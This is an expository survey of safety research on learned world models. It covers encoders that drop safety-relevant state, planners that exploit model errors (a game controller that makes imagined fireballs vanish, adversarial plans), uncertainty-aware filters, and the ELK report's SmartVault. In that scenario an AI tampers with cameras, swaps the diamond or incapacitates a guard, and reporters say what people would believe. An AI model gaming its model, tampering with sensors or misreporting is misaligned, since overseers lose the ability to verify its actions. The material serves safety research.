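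Whether D is finite depends on how the dropped part of the state behaves over time. In *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, Krichman, Sontag and Wang call a linear system detectable if any two trajectories that produce the same output approach each other. Here the output is the latent state. If the system is detectable, differences that the encoder drops die out on their own, so old uncertainty about them stops mattering. For nonlinear systems, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove that D is finite if hidden differences shrink at a steady rate, the hidden part's initial state and the forcing on it are bounded, and h does not change too steeply along a fiber.

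Safety requires less than full detectability, because a hidden quantity can grow forever without doing harm if h does not depend on it. For linear systems, the researchers call the safety function safety-detectable if no growing hidden mode affects it. If the function has this property, every barrier that meets the other conditions carries over to the real system with a finite margin; otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. An engineer who knows the equations can check for safety-detectability with a few matrix calculations before training any controller.

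The linear result does not cover hidden modes that neither grow nor decay. The drifting cart has such a mode, so it needs a separate argument. The result also assumes that the part of the state recoverable from the latent history stays bounded. Its negative half requires at least one run in which h does not rise without limit. Without this condition, a controller that never learned x₂ might still push x₂ in the safe direction from every starting point.

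### Learned encoders with similar model error

The fiber defect would add little in practice if you could already identify the bad encoders from model error. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian tested this by training 60 small encoders that compress the four numbers describing the cart and pole into two. They trained thirty to support prediction and imitate an expert controller, and the other thirty to do the same while also keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent state.

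The estimated fiber defect completely separated the plain encoders from those trained to retain position, with medians of 0.803 and 0.032 respectively. Some plain encoders gave almost the same latent state to a cart near the centre of the track and to one about 1.5 metres away. Model error did not separate the groups. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.27 for the plain encoders and from 0.38 to 3.49 for those trained to retain position, whose average was slightly higher.

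The researchers then checked whether the bound could guarantee safety anywhere. If σ + D exceeds the barrier's maximum value, no latent state leaves enough margin. At α = 4, 29 of the 30 position-retaining encoders had a usable region under the estimated bound, but none of the 29 plain encoders that they could evaluate did. A lower α makes σ larger, and at α = 1 only three of the position-retaining encoders had a usable region. The plain encoders had none at any of the four values of α tested.

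All but one of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track in every test run, so these counts don't measure how often it left. The exception used a plain encoder, and its barrier still read 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track. The estimates also come from sampled states, so they don't prove safety even for the better encoders. All the encoders received the true physical state, and the theory assumes a fixed, smooth encoder. The researchers leave extending the theory to world models that process images and carry memory as an open problem.

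### Counting mixed cells

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and a numerical safety function, but many robot logs record only whether each action turned out safe. If h can take only the values "safe" and "unsafe", a single fiber containing both values gives the maximum defect, so the defect cannot rank encoders. In their maze study, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian replaced it with the overlap, which they count from labelled transitions, each consisting of a latent state, an action and a label for what followed.

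A neural encoder almost never produces exactly the same vector twice, so a log contains no two transitions on exactly the same fiber, which is why the overlap uses cells of similar ones. Suppose a log contains 100 safe and 10 unsafe transitions:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 0 |

Cells B and C are mixed and hold 42 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 42%. This is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a cautious filter can refuse. Such a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard, so it has to refuse everything in B and C, but it doesn't have to refuse any other safe transitions. If the designers tolerate the two hazards in B, the filter can refuse only 12 safe transitions, but it misses a fifth of the hazards.

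The overlap depends on the size of the cells. A single cell containing every transition would give 100% if the log contained any hazard, while a separate cell for each transition would give zero. Comparing encoders therefore requires similar partitions. A filter that uses the full latent vector can distinguish transitions within a cell, so the minimum does not apply to it.

### Three places to use the safety labels

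The maze study compared three safety filters: one used a classifier on the unchanged world model's latent state, one used a world model also trained on the safety labels, and one used a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

The data came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes on the ball. The researchers grouped each design's latent states into 100 clusters and the pushes into nine bins. They then let the same planner steer the ball towards a goal with each filter in turn.

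| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent state | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model also trained on labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
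| True state, for reference | – | 25.9% | – | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The separate encoder prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters stopped the ball so often that more than 60% of episodes with a reachable goal ended with neither a goal nor a collision. They had fewer wall contacts than the separate encoder, partly because the ball moved less. The separate encoder still had the lowest overlap when the number of clusters was 50 (52–54%) or 200 (37%) instead of 100.

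The refusal rates depend on the trained classifier as well as the latent state. The same type of classifier refused more safe actions with the true state than with the separate encoder, although the true state contains everything relevant. The filter on the world model's latent state refused far fewer safe transitions than might be expected from its overlap of 96%, because it could make different decisions within a cell. The rates therefore don't show how well the best possible classifier would do with each latent state.

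The designs differ in more than their use of labels. The separate encoder has a different network architecture and a latent state of 20 numbers instead of 192, and it also learned to predict braking time. In the runs with the planner, its filter used the classifier trained alongside the encoder. Each of the other two latent states came from a single training run. The calibration used hazards from random pushes, so its guarantee doesn't automatically cover the pushes a planner chooses.

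### What a second encoder can recover

The separate encoder could keep information about the block because its input was the images, not the world model's latent state. But if two real states x and x′ produce the same observation, g(x) = g(x′), every encoder maps them to the same latent state. Earlier observations can help tell the states apart if they contain relevant evidence, such as footage of someone filling the rice bottle, and the formal argument treats such a history as part of the observation. In the two-coordinate system, however, the gauge readings have always been identical, so remembering them adds nothing.

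Real encoders may fall just short of this extreme. In the paired maze scenes of Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, moving the block changed the world model's latent state by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between hazardous scenes. The classifier's score barely changed, so its filter separated none of the pairs. A more sensitive readout could in principle use this small difference, but it would also amplify noise, as dividing by a small c does in the valve example. It is still an open question how much noise such a readout could tolerate and how long it would need to observe the system.

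## Planners that search until the world model is wrong

In the wax task, the controller happened to run into the model's errors. A planner that compares thousands of action sequences is more likely to find such errors, because it keeps the sequence with the best predicted result. That sequence may score well because it is good or because the model overrates it.

### Monsters that never fire

An early example comes from a video game in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. For *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained an encoder to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a dynamics model to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, by varying its 1,088 parameters and favouring the variants that survived longest.

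In some imagined episodes, an early version of the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Movements don't have these effects in the real game. The controller also received the dynamics model's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

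They made the trick harder to find by adding randomness. The model predicts a probability distribution over next latent states, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from it. The scores are the average number of time steps survived, with a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
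| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. The first row is poor evidence of exploitation, though, because at a temperature of 0.10 the imagined monsters never fired whatever the player did, and any controller would have scored well. The controller trained at 1.30 scored lower in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, but its results varied much less. Finding the best setting took 100 episodes of the real game at each temperature, which is acceptable when failure only means losing a game.

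The error was in the dynamics, not in the prediction of death. No fireball hit the player in the imagined game, so the prediction that the player survived was correct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise describes the case as exploitation of a flaw in the world model.

### The cross-entropy method

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned a fixed rule before it played. Many robot planners instead run a new search in each situation, often with the cross-entropy method. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use it with a world model that relies on a pretrained image encoder. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_g. The cost of a plan is

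C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the latent state that the model predicts for the end of the plan. The search then goes as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the latent dynamics and compute its cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs.
4. Fit the mean and spread of the distribution to those sequences, and start again from step 1.

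After a fixed number of iterations, the planner returns the mean of the distribution as its plan.

### Longer searches and worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran this search for 30 iterations, drawing 300 sequences each time and keeping the best 30. After every iteration, they executed the current plan in the simulator. Their main task, Wall, has 148 problems in which an agent must get from one room to another through a door. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 iterations, but on only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost, computed from the image the simulator produced, began to rise after iteration 11.

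Suppose plan P has a true cost of 2 and a predicted cost of 2, while plan Q has a true cost of 9 and a predicted cost of 1. The first random draws may contain nothing like Q. Once a later draw does resemble Q, the search keeps it because its predicted cost is low, and draws more sequences nearby. Tian and colleagues measured this shift by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did.

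This is why a model can rank plans well on average and still mislead a planner. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a rank correlation covers all the candidates, whereas the cross-entropy method acts only on those with the lowest predicted cost. The paper therefore also compares the tenth of candidates with the lowest predicted cost to the tenth with the lowest realised cost.

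Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised until a classifier mislabels them. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that its final plan fails, out of those that its plan solved at some iteration. On Wall, the planner had a working plan at some iteration for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

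They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some combinations used a second planner, MPPI, which takes an average of the candidates, weighted towards those with low predicted costs. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

The adversarial rate leaves out problems that no iteration solved. It could include plans that stay close to the threshold for success and happen to fail at the end of the search. But on all 61 Wall problems and all 21 problems in a cube-moving task where the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one, so the model rated it higher.

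Keeping every action within the range seen in training reduced the failure rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on the cube task, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The other failures on the cube task came from combinations of in-range actions whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

Tian and colleagues also tested how well scores computed from the predictions separated failing plans from successful ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.63. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training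 data as a real image would be. The search had selected these plans because their predicted endings resembled the goal, so an ordinary-looking ending is little evidence that a plan will succeed.

### Reading the actions back

A plan's actions provide another check on the predicted latent states. If the plan moves the agent far to the right, those states should show a matching movement. Tian and colleagues trained a small network, g, to infer actions from pairs of consecutive latent states in the recorded data. Their round-trip check applies g to each candidate plan's predicted states and compares the inferred actions with the planned ones.

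The comparison uses sums because these world models predict only one latent state for every five actions. Suppose an agent moves right by 3, 1, 0, 2 and 4 units. It ends up in the same place as an agent that moves 2 units five times, so the latent states at the start and end of the block are the same either way. The best guess for each action is the average, 2. Comparing the actions one by one would give this good plan a squared mismatch of 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 10. Comparing the sums, which are both 10, gives no mismatch. On a similar two-room task, a network predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a network trained on the individual actions did no better than always guessing their mean.

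With s(a_t) for the sum of the actions in block t, the mismatch of a plan is

r = the average over blocks of ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²

The planner then minimises C + λr, recomputing the weight λ at each iteration so that the penalty scales with the spread of the costs. Suppose λ is 2, a genuine plan has a cost of 2 and a mismatch of 0.1, and an adversarial plan has a cost of 1 and a mismatch of 0.8. The totals are 2.2 and 2.6, so the planner chooses the genuine plan. If the adversarial plan's mismatch were 0.5, its total would be 2.0 and the planner would choose it instead. The check works only when the adversarial plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by λ, exceeds the cost difference that mistakenly favours it.

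The table gives the results for the seven combinations with high adversarial rates. Each result comes from a single search without replanning. The adversarial rates are for the planner without the check.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
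| LeWM | Robot arm | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

Five of the seven gains are statistically significant. The gain is small for the robot arm, where turning forces act through more complicated dynamics and the sum of a block is less informative about the movement. The check did not significantly improve planners with low adversarial rates, and several of their success rates fell. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and not applying the check to planners with low rates.

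Stopping the search early was less effective. Even at its best iteration, the ordinary planner succeeded on only 56% of the problems on Wall. Replanning, in which the robot carries out part of a plan, observes the result and searches again, closed the gap on Wall. When each search stopped after 10 iterations, the planner had succeeded on 88% of them by its second plan, compared with 89% with the check. But a second plan is useful only if the first has done nothing irreversible.

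The check also works only when the model's prediction is wrong. When the arm hangs a cloth over the camera in the shed, the model correctly predicts a black image, so the check has no false movement to detect. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a similar test on models that generate actions together with an imagined future, and interprets a high score as a sign that the two are compatible, but a compatible future can still be harmful.

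### Wrong positions in the training data

The failures on Wall came from a mismatch in the released data, where an action moves the agent twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The world model receives both inputs and learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. The adversarial plans exploited this error with actions that were too large.

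Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and lowered the adversarial rate to 5%. Correcting the positions using only the images, without the simulator, worked just as well. The improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training. On a subset of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 84% success with corrected positions but only 42% with the original ones.

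It is hard to say which part was at fault. The model's predictions differ from what happens, so this is a model error. But the model had learned its data properly, and its error on held-out recordings looked normal because those recordings had the same wrong positions. The search matters too, since the success rate with the same faulty model was 56% after 11 iterations and 76% with the round-trip check. The replacement test doesn't identify the faulty part, because either a better model or a better search removes most of the failures. Wrong positions also cannot explain every result, as Tian and colleagues report no such fault in the cube or robot arm data.

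### From distance to harm

Tian and colleagues tested planners that minimised distance to a goal. The objective did not measure harm, and a failed plan left an agent on the wrong side of a wall or a cube in the wrong place. The experiments therefore show that search can exploit a latent world model, but not how often it would find unsafe plans that a safety specification accepts.

A planner can still choose a dangerous plan when the readout misses few of them. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 fast ways to dry the timber are safe, and that the readout misses 2% of the dangerous ones. It accepts the 10 safe plans and about 20 dangerous ones, so two-thirds of the fast plans that pass the check are dangerous. A calibrated miss rate of 2% doesn't prevent this, because a planner that prefers speed concentrates on the fast plans, most of which are dangerous.

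The 2018 game is closer to the case of safety specifications because its controller was trained to avoid a predicted death. The latent safety filter from the wax task is also closer, because training its fallback policy involves searching inside the world model for actions with a high predicted safety margin. If the model overestimates the safety of an unfamiliar action, the fallback policy may learn to choose it.

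### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy tried to prevent this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained five or ten small networks, starting from different random weights, to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Each network returns a mean and a spread. The networks tend to agree where the recordings contain many similar cases and to disagree elsewhere. Their disagreement is

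u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is a version of entropy. The subtraction separates ignorance from ordinary randomness. In a simplified case with two possible outcomes, suppose two networks both predict a 50% chance of each. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each separate prediction, so u is 0. If one network is certain of the first outcome and the other is certain of the second, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit but the separate predictions have none, so u is 1.

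A transition counts as unfamiliar if u exceeds a threshold ε. The filter then replaces the readout's margin ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the readout reports a failure or if the transition is unfamiliar. For example, with ℓ(z) = 0.4, κ = 1, ε = 1 and u = 1.3, the margin is −0.3. The rest of the method is the same as in the wax filter, so the fallback policy learns to stay away from unfamiliar transitions before it reaches them. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, an additional rule stops the robot and asks for human help.

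The uncertainty is assigned to a latent state and an action together, because a predicted state can look ordinary even when the prediction is nonsense. For example, when a simulated car drove into a region missing from the recordings, the model predicted that it would immediately be in a safe place. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, a filter based only on how familiar each latent state looked had a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Using disagreement about transitions raised this to 0.94. Tian and colleagues similarly found that predicted endings are a poor guide to whether a plan will fail.

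The researchers set ε using conformal calibration on held-out recordings of familiar situations, which limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar run for an unfamiliar one. The calibration doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of hazards, because nobody has a representative sample of the situations missing from the recordings.

The filter was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the share of failed attempts for controllers trained in three ways. The last column shows how often the arm ran out of time with the new filter.

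| Controller | No filter | Ordinary latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter | Unfinished with the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Trained to imitate safe runs | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Trained in a world model with a penalty on uncertainty | 63% | – | 26% | 33% |

The ordinary filter increased failures for the imitation controller. Seo and colleagues attribute such failures to overestimates of the safety of unfamiliar actions, which lead the filter to propose those actions. The third controller most resembles a planner that exploits its model, and its high failure rate suggests that penalizing uncertainty in the reward is weaker than treating high uncertainty as a failure. The new filter also made all three controllers much more likely to run out of time.

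On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware one.

The uncertainty-aware filter's advantage depends on gaps in the recordings. In the car simulation, with 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, the ordinary filter had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and the uncertainty-aware filter about 0.94. With 500 random drives, both reached 0.97.

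### Harm in familiar situations

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can mispredict a transition that counts as familiar. The wrong positions on Wall are probably an example, because networks trained on the same mistake can agree on it. Tian and colleagues tried a related defence on Wall, adding a penalty for disagreement among five predictors to the planning objective. This raised success from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check.

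Harm can also go undetected when the model's predictions are correct. In the two-coordinate system with zero model error, every well-trained network would accurately predict the same latent state, so their disagreement u would be close to zero while the hidden temperature rose. Similarly, u can be low for hot wax if the recordings include thousands of colour-camera images of it. This is because u measures how well the recordings determine the next latent state, and that may have little to do with the harm.

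If the shed's recordings contain no covered cameras, an uncertainty-aware filter may well reject plan C, because the networks were not trained on what follows when the arm picks up a cloth. If the engineers then add a hundred recordings of covered cameras, the networks all learn to predict that the image turns black and stays black, and u falls below the threshold. The filter will then accept plan C if the latent state still cannot distinguish a fire behind the cloth from a quiet night.

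## The SmartVault and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

If the latent state records the cloth in plan C, someone can fix the readout by going into the shed and relabelling the covered runs. In a report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, Christiano and colleagues consider a system whose plans are so complicated that nobody can supply the correct labels. They ask how to train a readout that still reports what the model represents, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

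### Guarding a diamond

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. A learned predictor forecasts future camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecasts, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for action sequences whose forecasts have high predicted ratings.

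The safety specification is therefore a judgement about predicted footage. People can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door on a thief, but the search also tries plans too complicated for them to understand. One of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage then shows a diamond on its pedestal, people rate it highly, and the system carries out the plan. The real footage matches the prediction, so a check for prediction errors would not reveal the problem.

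Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering in such cases, because otherwise it could not predict the camera's images once they stop showing the room. This is convincing for the moment of the swap, since the predictor has to distinguish a plan that leaves a fake on the pedestal from one that leaves the pedestal empty. It is less convincing for the following day if no later image could reveal the fake, since training then does not reward the predictor for continuing to represent it. ELK is only the problem of eliciting what the model represents, so a solution would not help with a fact that the predictor has dropped.

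More cameras, each watching the others, would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on sensors, because a more capable system might find a way around any given set and the owner would always be competing with their own security system. A guard who visits the vault and writes a report is in effect another sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

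### Two reporters

The proposed readout, called the reporter, takes the predictor's latent state and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the training examples, a weak AI system operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways that people easily notice. A reporter trained on these easy cases would ideally also answer correctly when a stronger system runs the vault.

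To analyse this idea, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others. The predictor fills in the variables for the first part of the footage and the actions, computes the probabilities of the rest, and reads off the second part of the footage. People reason the same way but with a different net. Their net may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's has a variable for the contents of every point in space.

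One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts from the predictor's net to the human one. It looks through the points in space until it finds the diamond, checks whether that point is on the pedestal, and answers accordingly. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. With z for the latent state, v(z) for the predicted footage, a for the actions and q for the question, the two reporters are

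direct translator: T(z, q)

human simulator: B(v(z), a, q)

where B is the answer that a person would believe. B is the same for any two latent states with the same footage and actions, even if the diamond is present in one and gone in the other.

The table shows how each reporter would answer the question about the pedestal in six cases.

| Case | Label people can give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
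|---|---|---|---|
| The door closes and the thief gives up | present | present | present |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief swaps the diamond for an obvious plastic copy | gone | gone | gone |
| The vault swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | none they can trust | gone | present |
| The camera replays old footage during a theft | none they can trust | gone | present |
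| A camera fault makes the pedestal look empty | none they can trust | present | gone |

Both reporters match every label in the first three cases, so the training score does not favour either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an outside commentary, compares the outcome to a coin toss. If training produces the human simulator, the search has the same problem as before, because a plan that fools people gets a high rating and the reporter then labels the diamond safe.

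Adding the hard cases to the training set makes the problem worse if people label them by watching the footage. The labels reflect what people believe, so a perfect human simulator matches every one, while the direct translator is penalized whenever people are wrong. If 10 of 10,000 labels are mistaken, the direct translator disagrees with 10 labels and the human simulator with none.

Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside for most of the report because they see several ways to reduce it. They could penalise an answer only if people are confident that another is better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, and drop the examples that people then feel unsure about. But even with perfect labels the two reporters get the same score, and they spend most of the report looking for a way to break this tie.

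### The builder and the breaker

The researchers test ideas on paper by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people reason. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would score at least as well. If the builder finds a contradiction in the scenario or shows that the good reporter would score higher, the breaker has to come up with another scenario. Otherwise the builder needs a new method.

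The breaker's scenario must be a clear-cut failure, but the breaker doesn't have to show that it is likely. The model must understand the question and represent the right answer, and the answer it gives must be plainly wrong about something concrete. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake counts, but replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", so they rely on human judgement. They argue that the lack of a definition has not mattered so far because none of the failures they found was a borderline case.

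### Better-informed labellers

The first way to break the tie is to get labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. An operator runs the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels whether the diamond is still there. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is still there. A reporter that simulates the observer answers "present", but the operator's label is "gone", so the direct translator scores better.

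The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. The simulated person notices whatever the operator did, so the reporter matches the labels as well as the direct translator does. The reporter still fails if a stronger system corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants might teach people such facts. Several proposed methods for training trustworthy assistants break a hard task into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these methods work and that the assistants can do scientific research and explain it truthfully. Operators could then carry out and label attacks that people would not understand without help.

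The counterexample to this proposal is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may learn a useful fact with far less computation than research that people can follow would need. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without a reporter, since otherwise developers might skip it. Within that limit, the predictor could still use facts that even the best-informed labeller lacks, and a reporter that simulates this labeller would fit every label.

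A third proposal, imitative generalization, tries to close this gap by searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. If it worked, the labellers would know everything the predictor had learned. But that picture may have no variable for "diamond", in which case the labellers could predict the footage very well and still be unable to label whether the diamond is there.

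Better labels reduce the harm even when a direct translator and a human simulator fit them equally well, because a reporter that simulates a thorough, well-taught person misses only the thefts that person would miss.

### Penalties on the reporter

The other proposals keep the labels and add a penalty to the training score. If two reporters answer every training question equally well, training will select the one with the smaller penalty.

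A penalty on complexity seems to favour the direct translator, but this advantage may disappear as the predictor gets larger. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only definitions linking human concepts to the predictor's variables. Those definitions may get longer with a larger predictor, but the human model stays the same size.

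Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The predictor simulates every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large square of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a constant speed. To recognise an object made of a million cells, the direct translator has to store the whole pattern, while the human simulator may need little more than the rule for how the object moves. The penalty would then select the human simulator.

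A penalty on computation time is more likely to work. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason about the footage again for every question. But the lookup takes longer as the predictor grows. If simulating a person takes a billion steps, a direct translator that combines a million variables is much faster, but one that combines a trillion is slower.

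The direct translator might keep its advantage if the training questions included problems that are very hard to solve from the footage but the predictor has already solved. It is unclear whether enough such problems exist. Decoding an encrypted message is hard, for example, but the predictor could not do it either. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would work.

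The next proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes its variables. The predicted footage comes last, and a reporter that needs it to say where the diamond is is suspect. The proposal therefore penalizes a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips, so that people watching the footage discover the theft. The direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

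In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will notice, and only then finds out whether the theft is possible. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter can save time by answering "present" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty favours it over the direct translator, and the reporter then misses the theft.

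Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. The penalty would fall on the human simulator, which needs only the actions and the footage. The direct translator would escape it because it depends on what particular variables mean and gives gibberish if they are rearranged. But the human simulator could also escape the penalty if it included a check that made it answer nonsensically with any predictor other than the one it was trained with. This check can be short if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

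### Comparing answers across cases

Each of the human simulator's answers looks reasonable by itself, but many together may show a strange pattern. Suppose that when a thief tries to take the diamond, the vault usually has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. In some plans, the vault also repeatedly reads one memory location. The predictor represents this as a way to corrupt the camera and assigns these plans a 49% chance of tampering. People notice the repeated reading but think it is harmless, so they still expect a 1% chance of tampering.

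In these plans the predicted footage shows the diamond about half the time. When it does, the human simulator explains it using the human model, in which a successful defence and tampering are equally likely. It therefore reports each in about 25% of all cases, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a defence in 1%, with no correlation between them. A penalty on unexplained correlations would therefore favour the direct translator.

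A bad reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for such correlations and adjust the answers until they disappear. It would have to find where people's expectations about the footage are wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor on many cases. The penalty on computation time would rule out anything that slow. However, a much smaller model might be enough to find the same mistakes. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could run many times and still use very little computation compared with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

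Several of these penalties defeat the simplest human simulator, so the breaker had to invent more elaborate reporters, some of which would contain a direct translator. For example, the reporter that takes the shortcut about people's beliefs still needs to recognise when the diamond really is there. If training reliably produced reporters of this kind, people might be able to learn the parts separately and discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that better penalties could get training to produce such reporters reliably, but put the chance below 50%.

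### Whether a method has to work in every case

This standard is arguably too strict. Real networks are not Bayes nets, and they may share more concepts with people than the counterexamples assume. A method could fail for an imaginary predictor and still work for every predictor that anyone builds. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. It argues that the approach is faster, because researchers can consider many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

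Christiano and colleagues mainly reply that evidence from present systems may come too late. A method that relies on people being able to spot deception could work well until AI systems surpass people in some important area, and then fail with little warning. If progress is fast, researchers may not have time to develop another method. They also expect realistic networks to use reasoning similar to that of Bayes nets, among other methods, and see no reason why a messier predictor would make an accurate reporter easier to train.

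The reply about timing is a good reason to look for a method that works in every case, but it does not show that the simple method, training on easy questions, would fail in practice. The ELK counterexamples are informal arguments rather than proofs. Like Toso and colleagues' constructed encoder, they show a possible result of training, without showing how common it is. Experiments, such as later tests on language models, are needed to find out how often training produces a human simulator.

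Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had to use a powerful system without a solution. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails probably gives the answer a person would believe, so if only one reporter describes a theft that no person could see, it is more likely to be right than the others. This argument no longer holds if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. They also expect the approach to fail for large models that learn or plan internally.

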